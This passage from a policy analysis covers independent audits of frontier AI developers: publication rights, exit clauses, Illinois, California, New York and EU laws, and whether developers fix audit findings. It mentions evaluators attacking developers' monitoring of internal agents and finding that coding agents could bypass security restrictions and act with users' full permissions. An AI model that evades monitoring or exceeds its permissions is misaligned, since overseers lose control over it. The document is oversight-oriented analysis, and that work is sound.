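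Evaluators need legal protection of their own. An audit contract could include a safe harbour, a promise that the developer will not sue an evaluator or withdraw access because of an unfavourable conclusion, as long as the evaluator has respected the limits on confidential information. It should also allow the evaluator to report an urgent danger to the authorities. In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for protection from retaliation, among other conditions for independent evaluation.

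Independent researchers who test public models have no contract that protects them, and a developer's terms of use may forbid the attacks they need to try. A developer could publish a general promise not to sue them or close their accounts if they act in good faith and report flaws privately first. But that promise would not bind customers, suppliers or prosecutors, so a complete safe harbour would require legislation.

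### Whether publication reduces access

The developers' most practical argument is that strict publication duties would leave the public with less information. A company that expects every weakness to become public might refuse an audit, limit it to a narrower subject, or tell its staff to say as little as possible to the auditors.

Evaluators take the risk of losing access seriously, as METR and Redwood did when they edited the Hugging Face report. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. A company that felt under attack might have refused the extra days. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

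Some of the year's best access came with weak publication rights, as in METR's November assessment and the monitoring pilot at OpenAI. But under Anthropic's new levels, METR has both the deepest access and strong rights to publish, while SecureBio has little of either. This doesn't prove that publication rights encourage access, because Anthropic knows METR well and trust may explain both.

The October negotiations are more informative. Within about ten days, Anthropic went from seeking strict control to giving up its veto over METR. In the meantime, Reuters had reported on the talks, and Amodei's promise of independence was already public. Anthropic clearly wanted the evaluation enough to accept publication without a veto. A developer that cares less about its reputation for safety might refuse, and voluntary commitments give the public little power over such a company.

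A duty to publish an evaluator's complete evidence could expose a developer's commercially valuable methods, but a duty to let the evaluator publish its conclusions and announce every redaction would reveal far fewer secrets. A developer that refused an audit over this smaller duty would mostly be objecting to criticism, and the access it offered on other terms would be less useful to the public. Evaluators should therefore insist on the smaller duty from the start and negotiate over the detailed evidence case by case. Laws that guarantee access would weaken developers' threat to refuse, although their staff could still cooperate reluctantly.

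### Exit clauses

An exit clause lets the developer block all the findings at once, which makes it the most extreme form of withholding. Charnock and colleagues mention it as one way to reassure companies that fear damage to their reputation. It makes most sense for a first audit, when neither side knows what the work will uncover or whether it can trust the other. A nervous company might agree to a trial audit only with an exit clause. Even if it later blocked the report, it would have learned about its weaknesses and could fix them.

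But a clause that lets a developer block the whole report can defeat every other limit on redaction. A developer that may not remove an unfavourable finding could block the report instead. It might not even need to, because an evaluator that fears losing months of work may soften a sentence to save the rest, and readers would not know about the pressure.

Suppose evaluators complete ten audits, four of which are unfavourable, and developers block three of those four reports. The public sees seven reports, only one of them unfavourable. If the developers block reports silently, the industry looks much safer than it is. If they have to announce each report they block, readers know that three are missing and can ask why. A company would then hesitate to block a report over a minor embarrassment.

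An acceptable exit clause would therefore apply only to a first pilot and would require the developer to announce its withdrawal, with the date and the subject of the audit. It would also expire before the evaluator delivered its draft, because a developer that had seen the draft would know exactly what it was suppressing. The developer could still ask for redactions in the agreed categories, and the evaluator could still report a serious danger to the board or the authorities, whether or not the report was published.

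## The case for disclosure required by law

In the United States in 2026, a frontier developer could refuse an outside audit, or agree to one and keep the findings secret, without breaking any law. Supporters of legislation think publication should not depend on the audited company's consent. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the country's first law requiring independent audits of frontier developers on 6 July 2026. According to the Springfield Business Journal, he said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but that many of them were captive to special interests. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel. According to the Daily Herald, he told reporters that governments had built safeguards so that people could trust those technologies, rather than banning them or leaving them alone.

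When audits are voluntary, the public learns most about the developers that are most willing to be examined. A legal duty also applies to unwilling developers, and if companies must publish their results every year, they cannot withhold the unfavourable ones.

Compulsory inspection is normal in other industries. Charnock and colleagues cite American rules that let inspectors visit nuclear plants, banks and meat producers without an invitation. However, government officials do most of this work, and bank examiners' reports on individual banks generally stay confidential. A law can therefore force a company to admit inspectors without requiring anyone to publish the findings, so the duty to publish needs its own justification.

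The opposing view is that voluntary arrangements adapt faster. Brundage and colleagues make a version of this argument, favoring private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and agility. But they also want governments to require audits of the AI companies they buy from, so they are not against legislation. The Business Software Alliance (2025), which lobbies for software companies, resisted more directly by opposing a California bill to regulate AI auditors. The White House chose a voluntary accord over binding rules.

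Events in 2026 give this view some support. The Illinois audits do not start until 2028, whereas Anthropic loosened its terms for METR within about ten days in October. But a developer can tighten voluntary terms just as easily, as OpenAI did between the spring report and its summer monitoring pilot.

### What Illinois requires

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year. These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

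The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework covers matters such as how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, protects model weights and manages internal use of its models. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

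Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits "examining model risks and mitigations", but the Act requires auditors to determine only whether the company substantially complied. An auditor would have to look at how the company assessed its risks, but would not have to estimate the size of those risks independently.

Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The audit requirement, read literally, covers this rule too. An auditor could then compare a developer's public claims with its internal records, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey. It is not yet clear whether auditors will interpret their task this broadly.

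The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It may restrict copying and note-taking, impose confidentiality, and insist that the auditor read the materials on the developer's premises. Although the developer chooses the auditor, the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

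The report must describe any material deviations from Section 10, explain the reasons for them and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have enough authority. The auditor lists the staff involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods and the kinds of information reviewed, and the lead auditor signs the report. This would give readers much of what they need to judge how thorough the audit was. Not every report in 2026 gave readers that much information.

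The developer then has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report. It may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Damage to the company's reputation is not a ground for redaction. The developer must also describe and justify each redaction, as far as the need for secrecy allows.

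This resembles the redaction statement that evaluators have negotiated for themselves, except that the developer writes it. The Act does not require anyone to say whether the missing passages mattered to the auditor's conclusions. It also gives the auditor no express right to object in public, and the developer may have bound the auditor to confidentiality. The next year's auditor might find an unjustified redaction, though a year late, because the redaction rules are part of Section 10 and the auditor must be able to see the full documents.

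The Act requires the developer to give the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general only a copy of the redacted report, although Cooley (2026), another law firm, writes that the developer must provide "the audit report". If either office asks for access, the same redactions may apply. But the Act exempts unredacted audit reports that the state holds from public-records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during a lawsuit. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

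On a routine reading, then, the regulator learns no more from the audit than the public can learn online. It does receive other confidential material. Large developers must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a compliant report or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit duty can apply to. The penalties alone are too small to deter a large developer, although a public lawsuit could drive away customers or investors.

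### California and New York

California and New York passed laws first, but neither requires an audit. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), signed that September, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report that includes how far third-party evaluators helped assess catastrophic risk. A developer that used no evaluators can comply by disclosing that. One that used them must summarise the results of its risk assessments but need not publish the evaluators' reports.

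The bill became weaker in the legislature. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures. A state emergency office now receives confidential summaries of those assessments instead. METR's most important reports of 2026 were also about internal use.

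As amended, New York's RAISE Act follows a similar pattern and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as versions of one template, to which Illinois added the audit requirement. New York and Illinois set the same penalties, and Wilson Sonsini notes that both expressly bar private lawsuits over violations. California has no express bar, and it lets covered employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing, which may matter to an auditor who relies on staff to talk.

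In September 2026, California added two laws about the auditors. One of them, SB 813, directs a state agency to decide by 2028 how organisations can qualify as "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Its sponsor, Jerry McNerney, told CIO Dive that AI needs more oversight as the public learns of its potential risks. But the law expressly does not require developers to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit. The organisations must report each year on their methods, funding and governance, but they need not report what they found at any company.

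An early draft of SB 813 would have protected certified developers much more than the final law does. According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Scholl criticised this kind of exchange. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it. This leaves developers some incentive to commission audits, and a court may also see the unfavourable ones.

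The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit". According to the final digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must give its report to the audited company, but the digest mentions no duty to publish it. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

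The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, supported both bills as a framework for safety and accountability. The bills may well improve the supply of competent auditors, but legislators softened AB 1405. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, while the final digest mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor could therefore apply to the company the day after finishing a favourable report.

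SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If the registry uses the same definition, a broader investigation like METR's November assessment may not qualify. Readers could then see a registered firm's narrow compliance audit as more official than a deeper study by an unregistered evaluator.

More audit laws may follow. DLA Piper (2026) reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have circulated a draft "Great American AI Act", which would require large developers to hire federally licensed verification organisations. Virginia has ordered a study of whether a similar system would work there. Illinois already allows developers to follow federal rules instead of its own, provided that those rules include substantially equivalent independent audits. That condition does not mention publication separately, so lawyers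 may argue about whether a federal audit with an unpublished report would qualify.

### The European Union

European rules require developers to disclose more to the regulator than to the public. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, among other duties. They can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still satisfy the Act by other means.

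Charnock and colleagues point to an appendix of the Code's safety chapter that requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. A developer is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. The requirement covers model evaluations, so it does not give outsiders a general right to examine how the company makes decisions.

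The developer describes its risk assessment in a model report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must include any available reports by the outside evaluators, within the limits of existing confidentiality agreements, or explain why there were none. The AI Office receives the model report unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions. The developer publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards from the summary.

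Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect the trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain. A European regulator who reads a worrying evaluation therefore cannot simply publish it, though the regulator can question the developer and eventually fine it. The public still has to rely largely on what the developer chooses to summarise, or on an evaluator that has kept its right to publish.

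| Rule | Who must have an audit | Required publication | Who gets the unredacted version | Permitted redactions | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | High-level summary and redacted audit report within 30 days | The developer; the state gets the redacted report | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
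| California SB 53 | Nobody | Safety framework; model reports that state the role of outside evaluators | No audit report required; a state office gets confidential summaries on internal use | Grounds similar to those in Illinois | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | The state's criteria for verification organisations, but no audit findings | No recipient specified | Verification organisations may redact their own annual reports on similar grounds | Suspension or loss of the organisation's status |
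| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Auditors' registration details, but no audit findings | The audited company | None needed, since the report stays private | Removal of the auditor from the registry and referral for enforcement |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Safety framework and model reports | No audit report required | Grounds similar to those in Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
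| EU Code of Practice and AI Act | Signatories must have outside evaluators test their most capable models, with exceptions | Summary of the model report, where necessary for systemic risk | The EU's AI Office | Commercially sensitive information; details that would weaken safeguards | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump promised to name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

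The accord does not legally require companies to publish anything, because no court could enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. The commitments reported at the signing also do not include releasing an auditor's findings. A company could hire an auditor, show the report only to its board committee, and still claim to have kept its word.

The companies could act on the accord at once, which is an advantage over the Illinois law. The accord also includes Meta, which rejected the European Code. But outsiders who want to know whether a signatory has kept its promise have no report to look for and no deadline by which one should appear.

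### Audits of large online platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year and publish it. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the Act, including its duty to assess and reduce risks to society, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

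If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to adopt a written response that explains how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or justifies rejecting them and sets out an alternative. Within three months of receiving the audit, the company must publish the report, the response and its own risk assessment, so readers see the criticism and the answer together. Illinois requires the auditor to make recommendations but does not require the developer to publish a reply.

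The platforms may remove confidential information from the public version, as well as details that would endanger security or harm users. But they must send the complete reports to the European Commission and a national regulator, with their reasons for each removal. Regulators can then compare the two versions, a check that Illinois lacks. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

The first reports appeared in late 2024. In March 2025, the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group published an analysis of the risk assessments released with them. The group found that the platforms wrote mostly about harmful content posted by users and much less about risks created by the design of their own services, and that they gave too little data for outsiders to judge whether their countermeasures worked.

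This criticism is more about the platforms' own documents than the auditors' work, but it means that an auditor can confirm a platform carried out the required assessment without readers being able to tell whether users are any safer. Still, the group could make its criticism, and compare several companies, only because the law had forced all of them to publish at about the same time.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

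New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, shows the risk of imposing duties without checking whether companies comply. The law requires employers that screen job applicants with certain automated tools to have an independent auditor test each tool for bias by race and sex no more than a year before using it. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and notify applicants about the tool.

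In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, for the required audit reports and notices to applicants. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5%, and notices from 13.

These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. When there is no report, an outsider cannot tell whether a company uses no such software, uses it but thinks a manager's involvement takes it outside the law, or ignores the law. The researchers called this "null compliance".

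In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the responsible city department had enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and three-quarters of the calls about these tools did not reach the right department. Enforcement that relies on complaints works badly when applicants don't know that software has rejected them and complaints don't reach the right department.

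Illinois has avoided part of this problem. Its audit duty depends on computing power and revenue, which leave less room for interpretation than how much a tool influences a decision. From 2027, large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone can then check whether the companies on the list have posted audit reports on their websites when they are due. There are also far fewer companies to check. A developer that wrongly decides it falls below the threshold would still be hard to spot, because outsiders usually have to estimate how much computing power it used.

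### Narrow audits and broad exemptions

A legal duty works best for facts that are easy to define, and the quality of an audit is much harder to legislate for. Illinois can require an audit every year, set a deadline for the report and make the auditor disclose its staff and methods. A developer cannot avoid these requirements by waiting for a more convenient year or a more lenient regulator.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks and to add safeguards if the score exceeds 90%. The auditor confirms that staff ran every test on time and that no model scored above 85%. The developer has complied, even if a model that scores 60% could already do serious damage. The Act requires the developer to define thresholds and explain its approach, but does not set the thresholds. An auditor could criticise the choice of threshold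 as a matter of best practice, but would have a weaker basis for doing so than for reporting a missed test.

The penalties may even encourage vague frameworks, because a promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to run a specific test before each release. Illinois partly counters this by requiring developers to publish and justify any material change to a framework within 30 days. This lets outsiders see when a company weakens a promise, but it does not help with promises that were weak from the start.

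The exemption for trade secrets would also apply to a broader audit. Many of Anthropic's November redactions might be lawful under SB 315. The company would have to describe and justify them, but the public could not examine the redacted evidence, and under the ordinary procedure neither could state officials. Illinois could reduce the risk of abuse by adopting the European rule for online platforms, which gives the regulator the full report and the reasons for each removal.

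The audit duty also doesn't cover voluntary work. If a developer invites an evaluator to attack its monitoring system or estimate how fast its research is accelerating, their contract still determines what the evaluator may publish. Such investigations produced nearly all the important findings of 2026. A developer could satisfy Illinois's requirement with an annual compliance audit, cite it as proof of independent scrutiny, and give evaluators less access for anything else. Legislators could make that harder by requiring developers to list every outside assessment they commissioned during the year, including those whose findings they did not allow to be published.

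## Whether developers act on published findings

A developer may fix a problem before an audit is published, although supporters of publication often assume that public knowledge of the problem prompts the fix. Managers first learn of the problem from the evaluator's private report, which can be enough to get a plain technical fault fixed. The prospect of publication gives them a reason to finish the repair before outsiders hear about it. After publication, customers, investors and legislators can also press the developer to act. The effect of publication itself would be clearest if a developer had the private report, knew publication was coming, and acted only after the report came out. None of the 2026 audits offers a clear case of this.

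### Repairs that came before publication

Anthropic made the quickest known repair, fixing a bug within a day during METR's March pilot at the company. OpenAI also reported its repairs before METR and Redwood published their summary of the monitoring pilot in October. Besides the gaps in monitoring, the researchers had found a potential way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions, CNA reported.

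Staff can usually fix faults like these without delaying a model or giving up revenue, and security teams want to know about them anyway. It is also hard to tell how much the evaluators changed. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring system during the pilot, while METR and Redwood assessed the system as it was on or before 21 July, so some weaknesses might have disappeared without the evaluators' work. Both companies also knew that a public account might follow. The clearest evidence of a private report's effect would come from audits that nobody planned to publish, but outsiders rarely hear about those.

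Developers also change documents while an evaluator is still reviewing them. In its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR assessed two versions, one dated 11 February and another it received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version. If METR had reviewed only the later version, readers could not have seen how its assessment changed between the two.

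### From the February report to the August report

METR also wrote two reviews of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, and comparing them shows which criticisms were easy to address. The updated review drops two issues because METR expected Anthropic to correct its wording. One was the misreported survey answer. The other was that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools, but the risk report left out "modest", which slightly overstated the result.

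Anthropic could fix both by editing a few sentences. Seven other issues stayed in the updated review, and METR rated four of them significant. They concerned the survey's design and gaps in the argument, so Anthropic would have needed new evidence or reasoning to resolve them. METR advised readers to use the original review and promised another update if Anthropic's changes to the public report affected its opinion. The updated review is weaker evidence than confirmation that Anthropic made the corrections, because it shows only what METR expected Anthropic to correct.

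METR also recommended that later surveys have more participants, neutral wording and an answer option for a probability below 1%, since the lowest option had covered 0% to 50%. It suggested that Anthropic report earlier signs of progress too, such as changes in the efficiency of its algorithms.

By August, Anthropic's case had moved in this direction. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company discussed acceleration short of full automation and cited leading indicators of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. These changes look like a response to METR, which may have hastened them, but the published documents do not show by how much. Anthropic had already shown METR some results of its monitoring for acceleration in March, before METR had sent any criticism.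 Its models had also outgrown most of the older tests, so it needed a new argument whatever METR thought.

In May, METR publicly corrected a sentence that made Anthropic's evidence sound more conclusive than it was. Three months later, Anthropic again published a more confident statement than its private analysis supported, this time about whether the speed-up had reached a factor of two. The second case is more arguable, since Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that the models of 15 July had not crossed the threshold. Still, the publicity in May does not seem to have made the company much more careful with its wording.

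METR's other follow-up, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), could not test whether earlier fixes worked. The section includes a long description of how Anthropic monitors its internal agents, and METR had attacked part of that monitoring in March. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they could judge Anthropic's account of the monitoring but could not attack the monitoring again.

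### What Anthropic did after the November assessment

Anthropic changed its official position within a week of METR's November assessment. The change appeared in its filings for a public share offering.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened to it, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research |
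| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment; Sam McCandlish promises a report from Anthropic "in the coming weeks" |
| 9 November | In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible. Under Anthropic's policy, the company can meet the threshold through a single model that could replace its research staff, or through an observed or expected doubling in the pace of progress. The doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to bring still faster progress. Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

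Anthropic warned investors on 2 November, three days before METR published its report, so publication came too late to explain the warning. By 5 November, Anthropic had also read the full report, because it had decided what to redact, and it had its own data. A company that sells shares can be sued for misleading investors about a serious risk, so Anthropic's lawyers had a reason to revise the text whether or not METR published anything. Publication may still have made the old position harder to defend.

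A developer can also admit that a threshold has been met without acting on it. According to NDTV, McCandlish is Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy. The report he promised was to cover where the company stood against that policy and "new steps we're taking to strengthen our safety and security practices", as quoted by ETV Bharat. A week later, Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" and that further reports would follow.

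Those implications could be considerable. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that by the time Anthropic reached this point, it planned to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. According to Zinner's more detailed account, Anthropic would record critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. It would systematically assess its models' alignment, partly by studying their internal workings. Its own testers would become better at defeating its safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined (these programmes pay outsiders to find flaws).

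An evaluator could now check which of these measures existed on 10 November and when the rest will be ready. The answers would be better evidence of whether Anthropic acts on findings than its change of position is. Even full compliance would not require Anthropic to follow the policy's more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to alone.

### A public audit with a comparison group

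Other fields offer better tests of publicity, because researchers could compare companies that faced it with companies that did not. The best-known example in AI is *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), which followed up an earlier audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). *Gender Shades* tested whether commercial software could correctly classify 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries as men or women from their photographs. It named Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, and found that software from all three made by far the most errors on women with darker skin.

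Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

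All three companies named in the audit had released new versions within seven months, and each did better than Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named. This is good evidence that the audit as a whole changed something, but weaker evidence that publication did, because the researchers had sent the companies their results privately before the study came out. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos at the start, so we don't know how much they improved over the same months. With only five companies, other differences between them could also explain the result.

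The repeat test was also useful as a check on IBM's own results. IBM had tested a new version on a similar set of photographs and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. Differences in the photographs or settings may explain much of the gap, but a reader who relied on IBM's figure would have thought the problem was almost solved.

### Publishing criticism only if a firm does not act

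The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates financial auditors in the US, uses the prospect of publication much more deliberately. Its inspectors write a report on each audit firm. The board publishes the part about mistakes in particular audits, without naming the clients, but initially withholds its criticisms of the firm's quality controls, such as how partners supervise staff or how the firm checks its own work. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, these criticisms stay secret for good if the firm addresses them to the board's satisfaction within twelve months. Otherwise the board can publish them.

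This arrangement rewards a firm for fixing problems, whereas a firm that expects publication regardless has less to gain by fixing them quickly. The threat is also credible, because the firm cannot veto publication. In October 2011, the board published its criticisms of Deloitte, one of the four largest audit firms, from a 2007 inspection.

Audit firms seem to lose business when the PCAOB publishes criticisms of their quality control. *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* (Nagy, 2014) found that smaller firms, which the board inspects every three years, lost market share after publication. That gives other firms a reason to fear publication, but it does not measure how many problems firms fix because of that fear, since the board keeps the criticisms secret when firms fix the problems. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) came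 closer by comparing foreign auditors whom the board could inspect with others whose countries kept its inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more doubts about whether clients would survive. But inspection combines private criticism, possible penalties and possible publicity, so the comparison does not show which of them mattered.

The secrecy also kept Deloitte's clients and their shareholders from learning what the inspectors had criticised until more than three years after the board sent the firm its report in May 2008. Even a twelve-month delay would be far too long for a frontier developer whose models may improve as much in one year as they used to in two.

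### The restaurant grades that may not have worked

Campaigners for disclosure have often cited the hygiene grades that Los Angeles County introduced in 1998. Restaurants received an A, B or C after an inspection and displayed it in the window. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Customers moving to cleaner restaurants did not account for the whole fall, so Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had become cleaner.

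Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the question in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more hospital data and separate records of reported illnesses. Their analysis did not support the earlier finding that grading reduced hospital admissions. A very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, which made the following years look better by comparison. The researchers found the same apparent benefit when they applied the earlier method to nearby counties that had not introduced grades.

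Inspection scores are a poor substitute for the hospital data. A restaurant can prepare for the inspector, and an inspector who knows that a B will drive away customers may be generous to a restaurant just below an A. Similarly, a developer could do better on whatever an evaluator publishes without becoming safer. For example, it could easily increase the number of recommendations it accepts.

### What carries over to a few AI developers

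The face-analysis study applies best to faults that outsiders can measure easily and repeatedly without the company's permission. For example, an evaluator can retest whether a public model refuses to help with cyberattacks, but can't retest the monitoring of internal agents unless the developer grants access again. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to reduce its errors, since more accurate software is a better product. Following a recommendation to delay a model or slow down research would require a developer to give something up, and none of these studies shows that publicity is enough to make a developer do that.

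Audit clients and diners can go elsewhere, but customers of a frontier developer have only a few alternatives, and most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe are not its customers. Anthropic's filings suggest that investors and governments may have more influence than customers. Frontier developers may also be unusually sensitive to comparison, because there are few of them and each one's rivals, recruits and regulators read the same reports.

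There are too few frontier developers for a statistical study to show soon whether publication leads them to fix problems. Evaluators could make future cases easier to interpret by recording four dates for every serious finding: when they told the developer, when they agreed to publish, when the developer fixed the problem, and when the finding became public. If most fixes come within a few days of the developer being told, the private report probably prompted them. A cluster of fixes just before publication would suggest that the deadline matters.

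The American audit regulator's method would also suit some findings. An evaluator could agree to keep the details of a weakness secret if the developer fixes it by a set date and passes a new test, and otherwise to publish a safe description. The public should still learn immediately that a serious finding exists, because permanent secrecy about every repaired fault would hide how often a developer makes mistakes.

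### Following up on a recommendation

Charnock and colleagues want the developer to publish a response and then regular progress reports, which readers could compare with the evaluator's list of unaddressed recommendations. But a company can agree with a criticism and carry on as before. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in its August report and then leaves its conclusions unchanged. A useful response therefore has to name an action that an evaluator can test, such as "agents will no longer be able to change this setting after 1 March", because a statement like "We will improve our monitoring" commits a developer to very little.

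The deadline for fixing a problem should depend on how much work the fix requires. Rebuilding the way a developer records what its agents do, for example, may take months. A developer that sets its own deadlines will tend to choose comfortable ones, but an evaluator may underestimate the work. The two could agree on a date in the private report and publish any extension, along with the reason for it and any temporary protection the developer has put in place.

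Retesting is the step most often missing from the 2026 audits. METR and Redwood could report only that OpenAI said it had made its repairs. Charnock and colleagues favour continuous assessment partly so that evaluators can check whether corrections keep working as the system changes. A retest can mislead if the developer has blocked the attack described in the report but not similar ones, so the evaluator should try variations. Sometimes a second evaluator should do the retest, because the first may be too attached to its own recommendation.

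When a developer stops making progress on a fix, the evaluator needs someone with more authority to turn to. Charnock and colleagues propose that each developer start by making a senior employee who oversees safety formally accountable for its response. This person knows the systems and can assign engineers, but may have designed the criticized practice or have to defend it in public. McCandlish, for example, publicly defended Anthropic's November redactions, so an evaluator who wanted to dispute them might reasonably prefer to complain to someone else.

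The next step is the board or a similar body with a formal oversight role, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. These bodies can overrule managers, but they might not use their powers. thezvi notes that the trust was authorised to request an external review of the August risk report and had not done so. A board that hears about a problem only from managers will tend to hear their version of it, so evaluators should be able to send the board the full finding and speak to its members without company staff in the room.

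Charnock and colleagues want cases escalated to a government body when the company fails to resolve them. American financial auditors already work under a strict version of this. If an auditor finds that a client has probably broken the law in a way that matters to its accounts, and senior managers do not put it right, the auditor reports to the board. The board then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission. If it doesn't, the auditor must send the report to the commission itself, whether or not it also resigns. Investors cannot sue the auditor for what it says in that report.

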